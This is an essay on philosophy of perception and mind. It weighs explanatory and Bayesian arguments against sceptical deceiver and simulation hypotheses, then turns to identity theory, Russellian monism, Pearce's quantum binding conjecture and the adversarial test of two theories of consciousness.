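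Three edges that meet at the corner of a box often look like a Y. Three separate sticks could also look like a Y from exactly the right position, but they would look separate if the viewer stepped to one side. If the lines stay joined and the angles between them change smoothly as she moves, a corner explains what she sees. BonJour's example is a matchbox, whose sides look like different four-sided shapes as one turns it. According to Hasan, these are all appearances of one box because they are all projections of it.

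Motion fits the pattern too, because a single speed for the observer, together with each object's distance, explains how fast the objects appear to move. Seen from a train travelling at 20 metres per second, a bush 10 metres from the track passes at about 115 degrees per second when it is directly opposite. A barn 200 metres away moves at about 6 degrees per second, and a church 2 kilometres away at about half a degree.

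The woman can work out from geometry what a plate or a box would project, as an artist does when drawing an imaginary room, so she doesn't need to trust her eyes to know it. This matters because the argument is supposed to give her a reason to trust them.

Hasan claims that the computer hypothesis can't explain the changing shapes as neatly as realism, which explains every view of the plate by one shape and one law of projection. But a sceptic can say that the computer stores a model of the plate and calculates its projections, which explains the series of ellipses just as neatly. Graphics software works this way, applying the same short routine to every object it draws. The sceptic's explanation would be poor if it replaced the plate with one file and each view with a further file, because it might then need a separate rule to get from the first file to each of the others.

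### What a copy needs

BonJour and Hasan both argue against the hypothesis of a deceiver who works from a model. BonJour points out that such a deceiver decides what we experience by copying what a material world would do. The deceiver hypothesis therefore requires both that a material world could produce experiences like ours and that the deceiver can copy its effects, while realism requires only the first.

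BonJour offers this argument tentatively. He wonders whether every rival to realism has to be a copy of it, and whether the argument makes realism probable enough to match our usual confidence. Hasan adds a difficulty that BonJour had mentioned elsewhere. If the deceiver is God, he can by definition copy anything, so the second claim adds no risk.

Hasan looks for the extra complexity in the deceiver's intentions. A demon who imagines a whole world has an idea for everything in the realist's world, so he isn't simpler just because there is only one of him. He also has to intend to deceive us, and nothing in the realist's world corresponds to that. If the sceptic drops the intention and says that the demon's ideas cause our experiences without it, there is no explanation of why the woman experiences her kitchen and not the far side of the moon or the inside of an atom, which the demon also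 imagines. Realists can say that she experiences only what affects her sense organs.

A sceptic could reply that the demon also imagines the woman's eyes and brain, and that there might be a law by which what happens in the imagined brain determines what she experiences. Realists need a similar law for real brains. The sceptic's story now adds only the demon to the realist's, so realism keeps a small advantage. The more closely the sceptic's story matches the realist's, the less reason there is to prefer one to the other, and the less obvious it is that they disagree about tomatoes at all.

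### Whether the data are too thin

Ernest Sosa doubts that experience gives us enough data to infer an external world, an objection Carter presents as a dilemma. If the woman describes her experience without assuming anything about the external world, she has too little data to support belief in tomatoes. To choose between theories, she needs correlations, such as the red patch growing as she walks towards the tomato. But if her data include walking and tomatoes, they already assume the world she is trying to infer.

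Hasan's examples show some middle ground. "The circular patch narrowed to an ellipse and then widened again" describes a pattern in the woman's experience without mentioning a plate. She also knows what she was trying to do at the time, so she can correlate the change in the patch with her effort to move her head, whether or not she has one.

Carter objects that replies like this still rely on borrowed concepts. To get from the way patches behave to the idea that objects never overlap, she must already understand what objects and places are, and he doubts that she could acquire these ideas from sense-data alone. He may be right, but this concerns where her concepts came from, not what her inference assumes. A physicist may have got the idea of a wave from the sea, but can propose that sound is a wave without assuming that there is a sea. The sceptic also has to use the idea of an object in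 space to describe a brain in a vat. Carter himself says that having beliefs about an external reality doesn't amount to presupposing it in the way Sosa objects to, so merely having concepts of it should be even less objectionable.

Memory is a more serious problem. Hasan's patterns occur over time, so the woman knows about them only if she can rely on her memory of earlier experiences. Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, points out that scientists who can fool a brain about its surroundings could also fool it about its past. They might have made the brain a moment ago and filled it with false memories. If the woman is justified in trusting, without further argument, what she seems to remember, it is hard to see why she can't also trust what she seems to see. But if she isn't, she can't use the data that her inference is supposed to explain.

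An inferential realist could reply that nobody can reason without memory, since even the sceptic relies on his memory of the premises when he reaches his conclusion. A person can follow an argument while doubting her eyes, but not while doubting all her memories. This gives inferential realists a reason to treat memory differently from sight, but it doesn't show that memory is more reliable, and it supports trusting memories of the last few seconds much better than memories of the last few years. They could instead treat the woman's present memories as the data, and argue that a real past best explains why she seems to remember such an orderly one. Either way, they have to accept that she has less evidence than Russell's story of the cat suggests, or allow memory a kind of immediate justification that they deny to sight.

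### Whether better explanations are truer

Even if the real world is the best explanation of our experience, a sceptic can ask why we should believe the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argued that we value simplicity and explanatory power because of our own interests, which are no guide to what is true. Nobody is justified in using what David Enoch and Joshua Schechter call "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation", which raises the question of what makes inference to the best explanation different. The obvious answer, that it has worked well in the past, itself relies on an inference to the best explanation and on a record of successes that comes from perception.

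Carter is critical of inferential realism but doesn't think this circularity is decisive. The same difficulty arises for any basic rule of reasoning, including the rules of deductive logic. If nobody can justify such a rule without using it, it seems unreasonable to demand that anyone do so. Hasan and Vogel also aim their arguments at a sceptic who already accepts abduction in science and everyday life, and doubts only that it can justify belief in an external world.

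James Beebe argued in 2009 that the abductive reply needs a justification of abduction that doesn't depend on experience. In *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (2017), he is more favourable to the reply, because he thinks that sceptics rely on explanation too. Suppose you are looking at a zebra in a zoo. The suggestion that it is a lion doesn't worry you, although it conflicts with your belief. The suggestion that it is a mule painted to look like a zebra is more troubling, because it would explain what you see. A sceptical hypothesis doesn't even have to conflict with your belief. Beebe repeats G. E. Moore's story of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke up to find that he was. While he was asleep, his belief that he was speaking was true, but the dream explained why he would have held it even if it had been false.

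Beebe is surely right that the sceptic's stories get their force from what they would explain. However, a sceptic can use the realist's standards against him without accepting them. Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same observation. He thinks the sceptic, by offering an explanation of our experience, tricks us into treating our perceptual beliefs as a rival explanation, when they never needed that kind of support. If Reynolds is right, inferential realists have accepted the sceptic's most important assumption before the argument starts.

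Van Fraassen also warned that the best explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Suppose the real-world hypothesis has a probability of 20 per cent, and each of 16 rivals has a probability of 5 per cent. The real-world hypothesis is then four times as probable as any rival but still probably false. Carter replies that the computer hypothesis is hardly a bad explanation if it differs from a good one by a single rule. That helps less than he thinks, because a large number of fairly good rivals would make the best explanation improbable. Hasan admits that the real-world hypothesis ought to be more probable than all its rivals combined, and that he has shown only that it is better than each of the traditional ones.

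### Working out the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly orderly experience favours the real-world hypothesis over a deceiver. Suppose we start with even odds between the real world and a deceiver about whom we know nothing else. If the world contains lasting objects and our senses are reliable, we should expect orderly experience, so suppose its probability on that hypothesis is close to 1. A deceiver could give us any experiences, but suppose only one in 1,000 would choose to give us orderly ones and be able to do it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1,000 to 1. Since we started with even odds, the odds in favour of the real world after we take our orderly experience into account are also about 1,000 to 1.

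Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, explains why the deceiver's figure should be low. He had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours 200 times, and every picture looked like static. Nearly all the possible sequences of experience for a brain would be just as meaningless. Scientists who kept a brain in a vat presumably wouldn't choose its experiences at random, but they might want to give it pleasure, or a funny life, or nothing but the sensation of purple. Even if they wanted to simulate an ordinary life in the twenty-first century, they would need a computer that never lagged and a program with no noticeable bugs.

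A sceptic can reply that the deceiver he has in mind gives us exactly the experiences that the real world would give us. This hypothesis predicts our experience as well as realism does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the comparison depends entirely on the prior odds. But Huemer argues that this reply only moves the improbability from the likelihood to the prior. If one deceiver in 1,000 would produce orderly experience, the prior probability that there is a deceiver of that kind is a thousandth of the prior probability that there is a deceiver of any kind.

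| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of orderly experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Some deceiver or other | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| A deceiver who mimics the real world | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The odds are 1,000 to 1 whichever deceiver we choose, which gives the real world a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the economist Bryan Caplan asked why we shouldn't compare the real world with a simulation of it, Huemer gave the same answer in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*: adding details to the sceptic's story lowers its prior probability by at least as much as it raises its likelihood.

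This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a sceptical hypothesis is as well supported as realism simply because it fits the evidence. But 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and Huemer declines to assign a probability to what the scientists would do. He relies on the principle of indifference, by which we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If a car took between one and two hours to travel 100 miles, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we treat all times as equally probable, but 2/3 if we treat all speeds that way. Huemer prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the time. It is much less clear how to divide up the purposes of unknown scientists, although only a strange division would make a flawless copy of an ordinary life one of the more probable results.

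Someone might also object that a *deceiver*, by definition, wants us to believe something false, and so is likely to give us convincing experiences. But then the prior probability covers only beings who want to deceive us, and not those with other aims, such as amusing us. Besides, someone who had never known another world would probably be taken in by almost any coherent one, even one very different from ours.

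The figure of nearly 1 for the real world deserves as much suspicion. Huemer's real-world hypothesis includes the claim that our senses are reliable. If we supposed only that external objects somehow cause our experiences, we would have to allow for badly wired nerves that turn every tomato into static. A realist can answer that reliable senses are to be expected in a world with natural selection, because creatures with useless senses don't live long. The sceptic can't avoid this part of the story by appealing to vats, because the scientists who run them also need working eyes, a stable laboratory and some history that produced them. A demon needs none of these. As Carter notes, it might deceive us by a single act, whereas the real world comes with a complicated back story, including physical constants that allow objects to form. Huemer's argument is therefore strong against vats and computers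 but weaker against demons, where the answer depends on whether a mind powerful enough to invent our world is a simple thing to suppose.

By the same calculation, a bad lot would be a real danger if there were, say, 1,000 other kinds of deceiver, each with as high a prior probability as the real world and a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing orderly experience. Given that experience, they would together be as probable as the real world. The sceptic can't get this result by dividing one deceiver into 1,000 varieties, because the varieties would have to share its prior probability.

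Critics of the abductive reply, including Beebe, have questioned whether there are any a priori probabilities. Huemer argues that there must be if we know any probabilities at all, because nobody can observe a probability directly. We may infer from many tosses that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but only if we already have reason to think the tosses support this, and that is itself a judgement about probability. He adds that refusing to assign probabilities wouldn't help the sceptic, who claims that our beliefs about the external world aren't justified. If we couldn't assess how well our evidence supports those beliefs, we couldn't tell whether the sceptic was right.

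Huemer is a direct realist and doesn't think we need any of this to be justified in believing that tomatoes exist. For an inferential realist, though, it matters whether ordinary people have the argument. Like Byrne, Sosa thinks that how people arrive at their beliefs matters, since someone who guesses a theorem doesn't know it just because she could have proved it. BonJour and Hasan think that ordinary people already have something close to the argument. The woman has never heard of Bayes, but she expects a plate to look narrower when she tilts it, and would be surprised if her tomato did the same. So an adult plausibly has most of the materials for the argument. It is less plausible that she bases her belief in the tomato on them, and even less plausible that a toddler does.

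### Whether a simulated tomato is real

David Chalmers answers the sceptic differently. He thinks we can't rule out that we live in a computer simulation, but that if we do, most of our beliefs are still true. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, quotes his example of a flower. If someone has spent her whole life in a simulation, every flower she has called real was digital. She has always used the word "flower" for those things, so she is right when she says there is a flower in the garden. She would be wrong only about what flowers are made of, as people were before anyone knew about atoms.

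This would deal with the rival hypothesis that mimics the real world perfectly, which is the hardest one for Huemer's argument to beat on the evidence. Huemer says something similar about any hypothesis that could explain only experiences like ours. He compares such a hypothesis to Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, which contradicted what nearly everyone believed but was a new theory about the world, not a form of scepticism.

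Champagne argues that real things will always differ from virtual ones, even if nobody can tell them apart at the moment:

- Somebody programmed the regularities in a simulation. If a technician switches a spotlight on and off over a film set at exactly the times of sunrise and sunset, the light is perfectly regular, but only because the technician keeps to the timetable.
- A simulation has a different history, because there must have been a world before anyone built the machine. A perfect forgery is likewise still a forgery if it didn't come from the artist's studio.
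- Every machine breaks down eventually, so a simulation will come to an end before the world that contains it.
- Virtual food can fool the eye and hand but can't nourish a body.
- A holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger.

Champagne also complains that Chalmers's argument is only conditional. Chalmers tells us what would be true *if* we had always lived in a simulation, but gives us no reason to think that we have.

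The complaint fails if Chalmers is arguing against a sceptic, because the sceptic's own argument depends on the claim that if the woman were in a simulation, her beliefs about tomatoes would be false. Chalmers can deny this without believing that anyone is in a simulation. Champagne's five differences are more relevant, but they show only that a digital tomato differs from one grown on a vine outside the simulation. Chalmers can agree and reply that the woman has never spoken about tomatoes of that kind, and that by her standards a digital tomato is as nourishing as anything else she has eaten. Champagne's argument is more convincing when applied to someone who puts on a headset for an afternoon, since that person learned the word "tomato" from non-digital tomatoes.

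Chalmers's reply doesn't help a woman whose brain was put into a vat last night. She learned her words outside, so when she says there is a tomato on the counter, she means the kind of tomato she knew before, and she is wrong. The reply also doesn't help if a demon feeds her one experience after another without keeping any model of a tomato, because then her word has nothing lasting to refer to. And if the simulation includes her husband's face and voice but nobody who has his experiences, she is badly wrong to believe that someone is there, which matters more to her than what tomatoes are made of.

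An inferential realist who accepts Chalmers's reply also has to weaken her own hypothesis, which was that lasting objects in space cause our experiences. A file may last and cause experiences, but it is two metres from the woman or to the left of the spoon only in the sense that the program treats it as if it were. For the hypothesis to be true in a simulation, "in space" has to mean "in whatever relations play the role of space". That makes the hypothesis easier to defend against the sceptic, but it brings back Newman's objection that a claim about structure alone has almost no content.

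## What follows for claims about the physical basis of experience

Suppose the woman lies in a brain scanner while a neuroscientist shows her a picture of a tomato. He hears her say over the intercom that she sees something red, and he sees a patch light up on an on-screen map of her visual cortex. He concludes that activity in that patch is the physical basis of her experience. His evidence consists of her reports and his recordings, and both reach him through his own experience of sounds and coloured shapes.

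If inferential realists are right, a neuroscientist who watches a woman's brain activity on a screen while she looks at a tomato knows about her brain by inference, just as she knows about the tomato. He also has to infer her experience, since he can't have it himself. She knows about her experience by having it, but she would have to look at a screen too to find out about her brain activity. The claim that experience is brain activity therefore links something she knows by having it to something everyone knows only by inference. The claim could still be true, since we know about Neptune by inference too, but the reliance on inference raises the question of how much anyone can learn this way about what a brain is like.

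### Russell's physiologist

Russell (1950), in *Mind and Matter*, thought that people overestimate how much looking at a brain tells them. He describes a physiologist examining a patient's living brain. According to common sense, the physiologist sees the brain, and what he sees is matter. What he sees is also nothing like what the patient is thinking, so people conclude that mind and matter are quite different things.

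Russell objects that they are comparing the wrong things. Light from the patient's brain has to affect the physiologist's eyes and then his brain before he has the experience called "seeing the other man's brain". He experiences an event in his own mind, and Russell holds that this event is also in the physiologist's brain. Someone who contrasts the grey, wet look of the tissue with the patient's thoughts is contrasting two people's experiences, which we should expect to differ. The physiologist can learn about the structure of the patient's brain, but he "has no right to say" that its contents differ from those of the patient's mind.

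Russell distinguishes two kinds of space to explain how the physiologist's experience can be in his head when the brain he sees seems to be an arm's length away. In the physiologist's visual field, the brain appears beyond his hands. But we locate things in physical space by their causes and effects, and the immediate causes and effects of his experience are in his head, so that is where the experience is. Hamilton, in *Russell and the Metaphysics of Neutral Monism*, illustrates the distinction with Macbeth's dagger, which has a position in Macbeth's visual field although there is no dagger in physical space. By Hamilton's count, locating such a percept takes six coordinates, three for its place in the visual field and three for its place in the brain.

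### Seeing a brain, and what makes one see it

Russell's biographer Ray Monk found this sort of argument "spectacularly unconvincing", though Hamilton complains that Monk never says where it goes wrong. The usual objection is that Russell confuses seeing with the cause of seeing. The event in the physiologist's brain helps to explain how he sees the patient's brain, but it is not what he sees. Similarly, a camera photographs a wedding through changes in its sensor, but the photograph is still of the wedding. *The Fourth Way* makes the related complaint that Russell, in his use of sense-data, replaces talk of seeing a colour with talk of sensing one.

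The philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that seeing is the last effect in a causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that we can ask what made a man flinch, but "what made him see?" has no answer of the same kind, because seeing is not a state or process he undergoes.

The critics are right about the word "see", and Russell partly admits it when he says that what the physiologist sees is in his own mind *if* "what he sees" means something he experiences. Ryle's point doesn't rule out the experience, because a man who hallucinates a brain still experiences something even though he sees nothing.

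The fact that a brain doesn't look like a thought is no evidence that it contains no thoughts. This is Russell's most important conclusion, and it doesn't depend on his odd use of "see". Even if the physiologist does see the patient's brain, the physiologist may not know what it is, just as people saw water for thousands of years without seeing that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. A direct realist can therefore accept Russell's conclusion. She only has to reject his further claim that the physiologist learns nothing about the brain except its structure.

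### One event with two descriptions

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory, according to which experiences are brain processes in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. People can know one thing in two ways without realising it. For example, a woman might recognise her neighbour by sight and also receive anonymous letters from her, without suspecting that the neighbour wrote them. Similarly, people know their experiences by having them and their brain activity only by inference, but the two could still be the same thing.

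Russell offered his own version as a simple and unifying hypothesis that he couldn't prove. He thought that at least some of the events that make up a living brain are the same events that make up the mind. Physics and psychology arrange these events in different orders, as a post office directory lists the same people once by address and once alphabetically. If someone reads a telegram saying that he is ruined, a physicist can trace his visual sensation back to his eye and the light that reached it, while a psychologist will be more interested in the thoughts that follow. The sensation belongs to both orders and is therefore both physical and mental.

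Scholars disagree about whether Russell always identified percepts with brain events. Wilson, in *Russell's later theory of perception*, argues that in *Human Knowledge* (1948) Russell does not identify the two and says only that they happen at the same time. By 1950, at any rate, he was using the word "identical".

Any identity theory faces the grain problem. The red of the woman's tomato looks smooth and simple, while the activity in her visual cortex involves enormous numbers of cells and ions. If the two are the same thing, they should have the same structure. Hamilton replies on Russell's behalf that any region of the brain, however small, contains a vast number of overlapping events, and that her percept is only one of them. This explains why most of what happens in her cortex is missing from her experience, but not why physiologists, who study the cortex in great detail, never seem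 to need a single smooth event in their account of it.

### What physics leaves out

Russellian monists think that physics describes how things behave but not what they are like in themselves, much as the rules of chess specify that a bishop moves diagonally but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. Physicists describe an electron's charge, for example, by how it makes the electron attract and repel other things. According to Russellian monism, experience reveals the intrinsic nature of some of the things whose structure physics describes. One attraction of this view is that it allows experience to affect behavior. If the woman reaches for the tomato because it looks ripe, her experience is part of the physical process that moves her arm.

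Russellian monism fits well with inferential realism, especially the version on which we can infer only the structure of the external world, but inferential realism doesn't imply it. Russellian monists also have to say that we learn what something is like in itself by having an experience. Someone could object that through introspection we learn only how our experiences compare with one another, for instance that red is more like orange than like green. That seems false of pain, which is bad whatever we compare it with.

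Russell refused to guess whether the rest of the world resembles our experiences. Others have argued that all matter is experiential in its intrinsic nature, because the particles in brains are of the same kinds as those in rocks. They are generalizing from a biased sample, as someone who could only hear would be if she concluded that everything makes a noise. The only intrinsic natures a person could know by having them are those of her own experiences, so she would find experience whatever rocks were like.

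Philosophers also disagree about whether to call Russell a physicalist. Strawson (2022) does, because he uses "physicalism" for a view that includes full realism about consciousness. Hamilton does not, because on Russell's theory events have an intrinsic nature that physics doesn't capture. They seem to disagree more about what "physical" means than about Russell's theory.

Idealists say that the brain is how a mind appears to someone observing it. They can accept that a bullet in the visual cortex causes blindness. On their view, the bullet and the cortex are both appearances of mental processes, and the first process has disrupted the second. They still have to explain why some mental processes look like brains and others look like tomatoes.

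Direct realists hold that we know brains at least as directly as we know our own experiences. The intentionalists among them can accept the identity theory. Naive realists can't accept it for seeing, because they think that when we see a tomato, the tomato is part of the experience, and the tomato is not in the brain.

John Searle, an intentionalist, held that seeing takes place inside the head. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his reasoning with an example in which Pia watches Sid pick his teeth in a restaurant. When she closes her eyes, she stops seeing him, but he goes on picking his teeth. The reviewer is right that this doesn't show where the seeing takes place, since a tug-of-war also ends when one team lets go, yet it doesn't take place inside that team.

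| View | What the woman's experience of the tomato is | What the scientist's recordings measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Activity in her brain | The experience itself |
| Russellian monism | The intrinsic nature of some of that activity | Its structure |
| Idealism | Part of a reality that is mental throughout | How her experience appears from outside |
| Naive realism | A relation between her and the tomato | The part of the process inside her head |

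### Pearce's physicalism

In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce agrees with physicalists that the equations of physics describe the natural world completely. He rejects materialism, which he defines as the view that whatever the equations describe is not experience. He conjectures that the fundamental fields of physics consist of experience, and that the solutions to the equations encode what each experience is like. Unlike Berkeley, he thinks the world existed long before there were minds to perceive it. He says that inferential realism doesn't commit anyone to his conjecture, which is much bolder.

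David Chalmers has objected that there are too few basic physical properties to account for the variety of experience. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin as every other, so it is hard to see where both redness and the taste of lemon could come from. Pearce answers that in quantum field theory the basic things are fields, which take a vast range of values. He admits that nobody knows how to infer an experience from those values.

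His conjecture also makes it puzzling that the woman has *one* experience of a round, red tomato. Different groups of neurons respond to colour, edges and movement. If each group has its own small experience, something must combine them. Brain damage can interfere with this process. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see movement. Many neuroscientists suspect that neurons bind features together by firing in synchrony. Pearce thinks synchrony can't be enough. If a thousand people felt a pinprick at the same moment, no giant mind would feel a great pain, even if they were all communicating.

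In quantum mechanics, a superposition is a single state of a whole system, not a collection of separate states. Pearce therefore proposes that when the woman sees the tomato, the neurons that respond to its redness, roundness and other features are in a superposition, and that this superposition is her unified experience. He accepts some strange consequences, such as that superfluid helium would presumably have a simple, unchanging experience.

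The conjecture depends on the assumption that a unified experience needs a unified physical state. In a passage that BLTC Research reproduces, the physicist Max Tegmark points out that features spread across a whole system also matter in classical physics. For instance, a vibrating string has a pitch, although no short piece of it vibrates at that pitch by itself. Pearce can reply that a vibration is still only a pattern among separate parts. His pinprick example is good evidence that experiences aren't united just by happening at the same time. But the neurons in one brain are far more closely connected than a thousand people are, and they jointly control one body, so the example doesn't rule out that some such connection could be enough.

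### How long a superposition lasts

A system's superposition is lost for practical purposes once its surroundings carry information about which of the superposed states it is in. Physicists call this decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how fast it happens in the brain.

A neuron fires when sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Tegmark calculated that about a million ions cross in a typical nerve fibre 10 centimetres long. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have about a million ions both inside and outside it, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. The superposition would end when any one of them collided with another ion or a water molecule, because the collision would reveal the ion's position. This would take about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds with one ion, but with a million the first collision would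 come about a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

| Superposition | What destroys it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ seconds |
| Neuron firing and not firing | Electrical forces from nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Disturbance at two places in a microtubule | Electrical forces from more distant ions | 10⁻¹³ seconds |

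A neuron takes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ seconds to fire, at least a million billion times as long as any of the estimates of how long a superposition lasts in a neuron. Tegmark concluded that the processes involved in thinking are classical. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees that any superpositions in the brain would disappear far too soon to affect thought.

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied to Tegmark and revised his figure for microtubules upwards. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, however, they accepted his result for neurons, which are the subject of Pearce's conjecture.

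Pearce also accepts Tegmark's figures but rejects his conclusion. He suggests that the brain runs through a series of superpositions, at about 10¹³ to more than 10²⁰ a second, as a film runs through 24 frames a second. The woman doesn't notice any gaps because no superposition represents one.

That is a reasonable answer about gaps, since having no experience for a moment is different from experiencing a gap. The distances are a bigger problem. In 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, light travels about 0.03 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Neurons that respond to colour and to movement can be centimetres apart, so no process could bring them into the right superposition within a single frame. The pattern would have to come from earlier interactions and survive from frame to frame. Pearce suggests that learning makes some neuronal states less prone to decoherence than others, but the difference would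 have to be enormous for this to help.

### Looking for interference

Pearce published a version of his conjecture in 2014, in *Does physicalism entail monistic idealism?*, and Qualia Computing's *Schrödinger’s Neurons* (2016) records that he presented it at a conference on consciousness in Tucson. His proposed experiment uses neurons in a dish, because he thinks experiments on living people or cats will be impossible for the foreseeable future:

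1. Researchers train a network of living neurons to recognise several different inputs.
2. For each input, they use ordinary methods to find out which neurons fire together.
3. They look for interference, the telltale sign of a superposition, on timescales shorter than a femtosecond.
4. They check whether the neurons in the superposition are exactly the ones that fire together.

Pearce predicts that the interference will perfectly match what the network recognises, but hardly anyone else does. The conjecture is false if there is no interference, because that would mean superpositions break down in neurons. It is also false if the interference has nothing to do with what the network recognises, because the superpositions would then be only noise.

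He deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong. But the experiment is far beyond present techniques. Physicists have detected interference in molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms by sending them through a grating. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for living neurons, which researchers can't cool to slow decoherence.

A perfect match would be a remarkable discovery about neurons and would make Pearce's account of binding much more credible, but it wouldn't show that the superposition *is* an experience. A network in a dish can't report what it is like to recognise something, so researchers would only have matched one physical pattern with another. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, which proposes that experience arises whenever a superposition forms, describes a series of experiments that might eventually link human brains to quantum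 computers. A person at one end of such a link could at least report their experience, but reports show what accompanies an experience, which may be different from what the experience is.

### Two theories put to the test

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report an unusually careful comparison of two more conventional theories by neuroscientists in the Cogitate Consortium. The consortium included supporters of both theories and researchers who favoured neither. Its members agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it, and the neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

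According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole. The theory's supporters think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the brain.

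The researchers tested 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields from the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each of which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object. When those were the targets, the letters and shapes didn't matter, so the researchers could study brain activity when people saw something without having to do anything about it.

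| Question | Workspace theory predicts | Integrated information theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | The front must carry it | The back carries it, and the front adds nothing | The back carried all the kinds tested, the front only some, and adding the front didn't help |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Bursts at the front when the picture appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | Some lasting activity at the back, but no burst at the front when the picture disappeared |
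| Which areas work in synchrony? | The front and areas for faces or objects, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | No lasting synchrony at the back, and mixed evidence for the brief kind |

The researchers used recordings from implanted electrodes to tell faces from objects. Their accuracy was more than 95 per cent with activity from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent with activity from the front, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They could also use activity from the back to tell which way a face was turned, but could almost never do so with activity from the front.

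None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicts. This is awkward for the theory, because a person's experience changes when a face vanishes from the screen. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. The lack of lasting synchrony there was the clearest result against integrated information theory, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for this prediction. Neither theory did well on the measure of synchrony agreed in advance. Using a different measure afterwards, the researchers found brief connections with the front of the brain, which fit workspace theory.

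Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* agrees that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and argues that the more important lesson is about what such measurements can reveal. The researchers have since released the magnetic recordings for others to analyse, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

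### Correlation, constitution and identity

Two things are correlated if they regularly occur together, as a falling barometer and a storm do. A correlation between brain activity and experience leaves open how the two are related. If the activity *constitutes* the experience, it makes up the experience, as bronze makes up a statue. If the two are identical, they are the same thing.

The two theories seem to make different kinds of claim. In Nautilus's description, workspace theory "associates" consciousness with broadcasting information, while integrated information theory "identifies" it with a network's causal structure. The experiment didn't test that identity. Ferrante and colleagues say the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested each theory's claims about where and when things happen in the brain. A theorist could respond to a bad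 result by changing those claims and keeping the core.

The experiment wasn't designed to find the neural correlates of consciousness. The participants saw every picture clearly, so it didn't compare seeing a face with failing to notice one. Brain activity that accompanied seeing a face might therefore reflect processing that would have happened without any experience of the face. The researchers defend showing every picture clearly by arguing that if a theory's prediction fails under these conditions, nobody can blame a weak signal.

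Every view in this debate can accept the results. The electrodes at the back kept recording activity while a face was on the screen. An identity theorist can say that this activity is part of the experience of the face, and a Russellian monist can say that the experience is the activity's intrinsic nature. An idealist can call the activity the outward appearance of the experience. A naive realist can say that it helps to put the person in touch with the face. A dualist can say that the activity and the experience are different things linked by laws of nature. If there had been a burst of activity at the front when the face disappeared, each of them could have said the same about that.

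Such data can still refute an identity claim, because if two things are identical, one can't exist without the other. The researchers found that information about which way a face was turned faded from the activity at the back of the brain after half a second, although the face could stay on the screen for three times as long. If people went on seeing which way it was turned, that part of their experience can't be identical with the activity the researchers analysed. Unless their methods missed something, anyone who wants to identify it with brain activity has to find other activity that lasts as long as the experience does.

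Experiments that intervene in the brain can provide evidence of causation, not just correlation. When researchers stimulated a face-selective area of a patient's brain, he saw faces on whatever he looked at, which is good evidence that activity there can cause such experiences. But causes are normally distinct from their effects, so this doesn't establish that the experience is identical to the brain activity either.

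Chemists established that water is H₂O by showing that the behaviour of H₂O molecules explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt, not by finding that the two always occur together. Identity theorists hope to do the same for experience by showing that brain activity explains everything experience does, including what people say about it. Their critics reply that this explanation would leave out what it is like to see red. More recordings of brain activity won't settle the disagreement, since both sides can expect the same recordings.

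The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the choice depends on the prior odds. An inferential realist who believes in tomatoes because they are the simplest explanation of her experience should also give the identity theory some credit for being simpler than dualism. But simplicity helps her much less in choosing between the identity theory, Russellian monism and idealism, because each has a version on which there is only one kind of thing.
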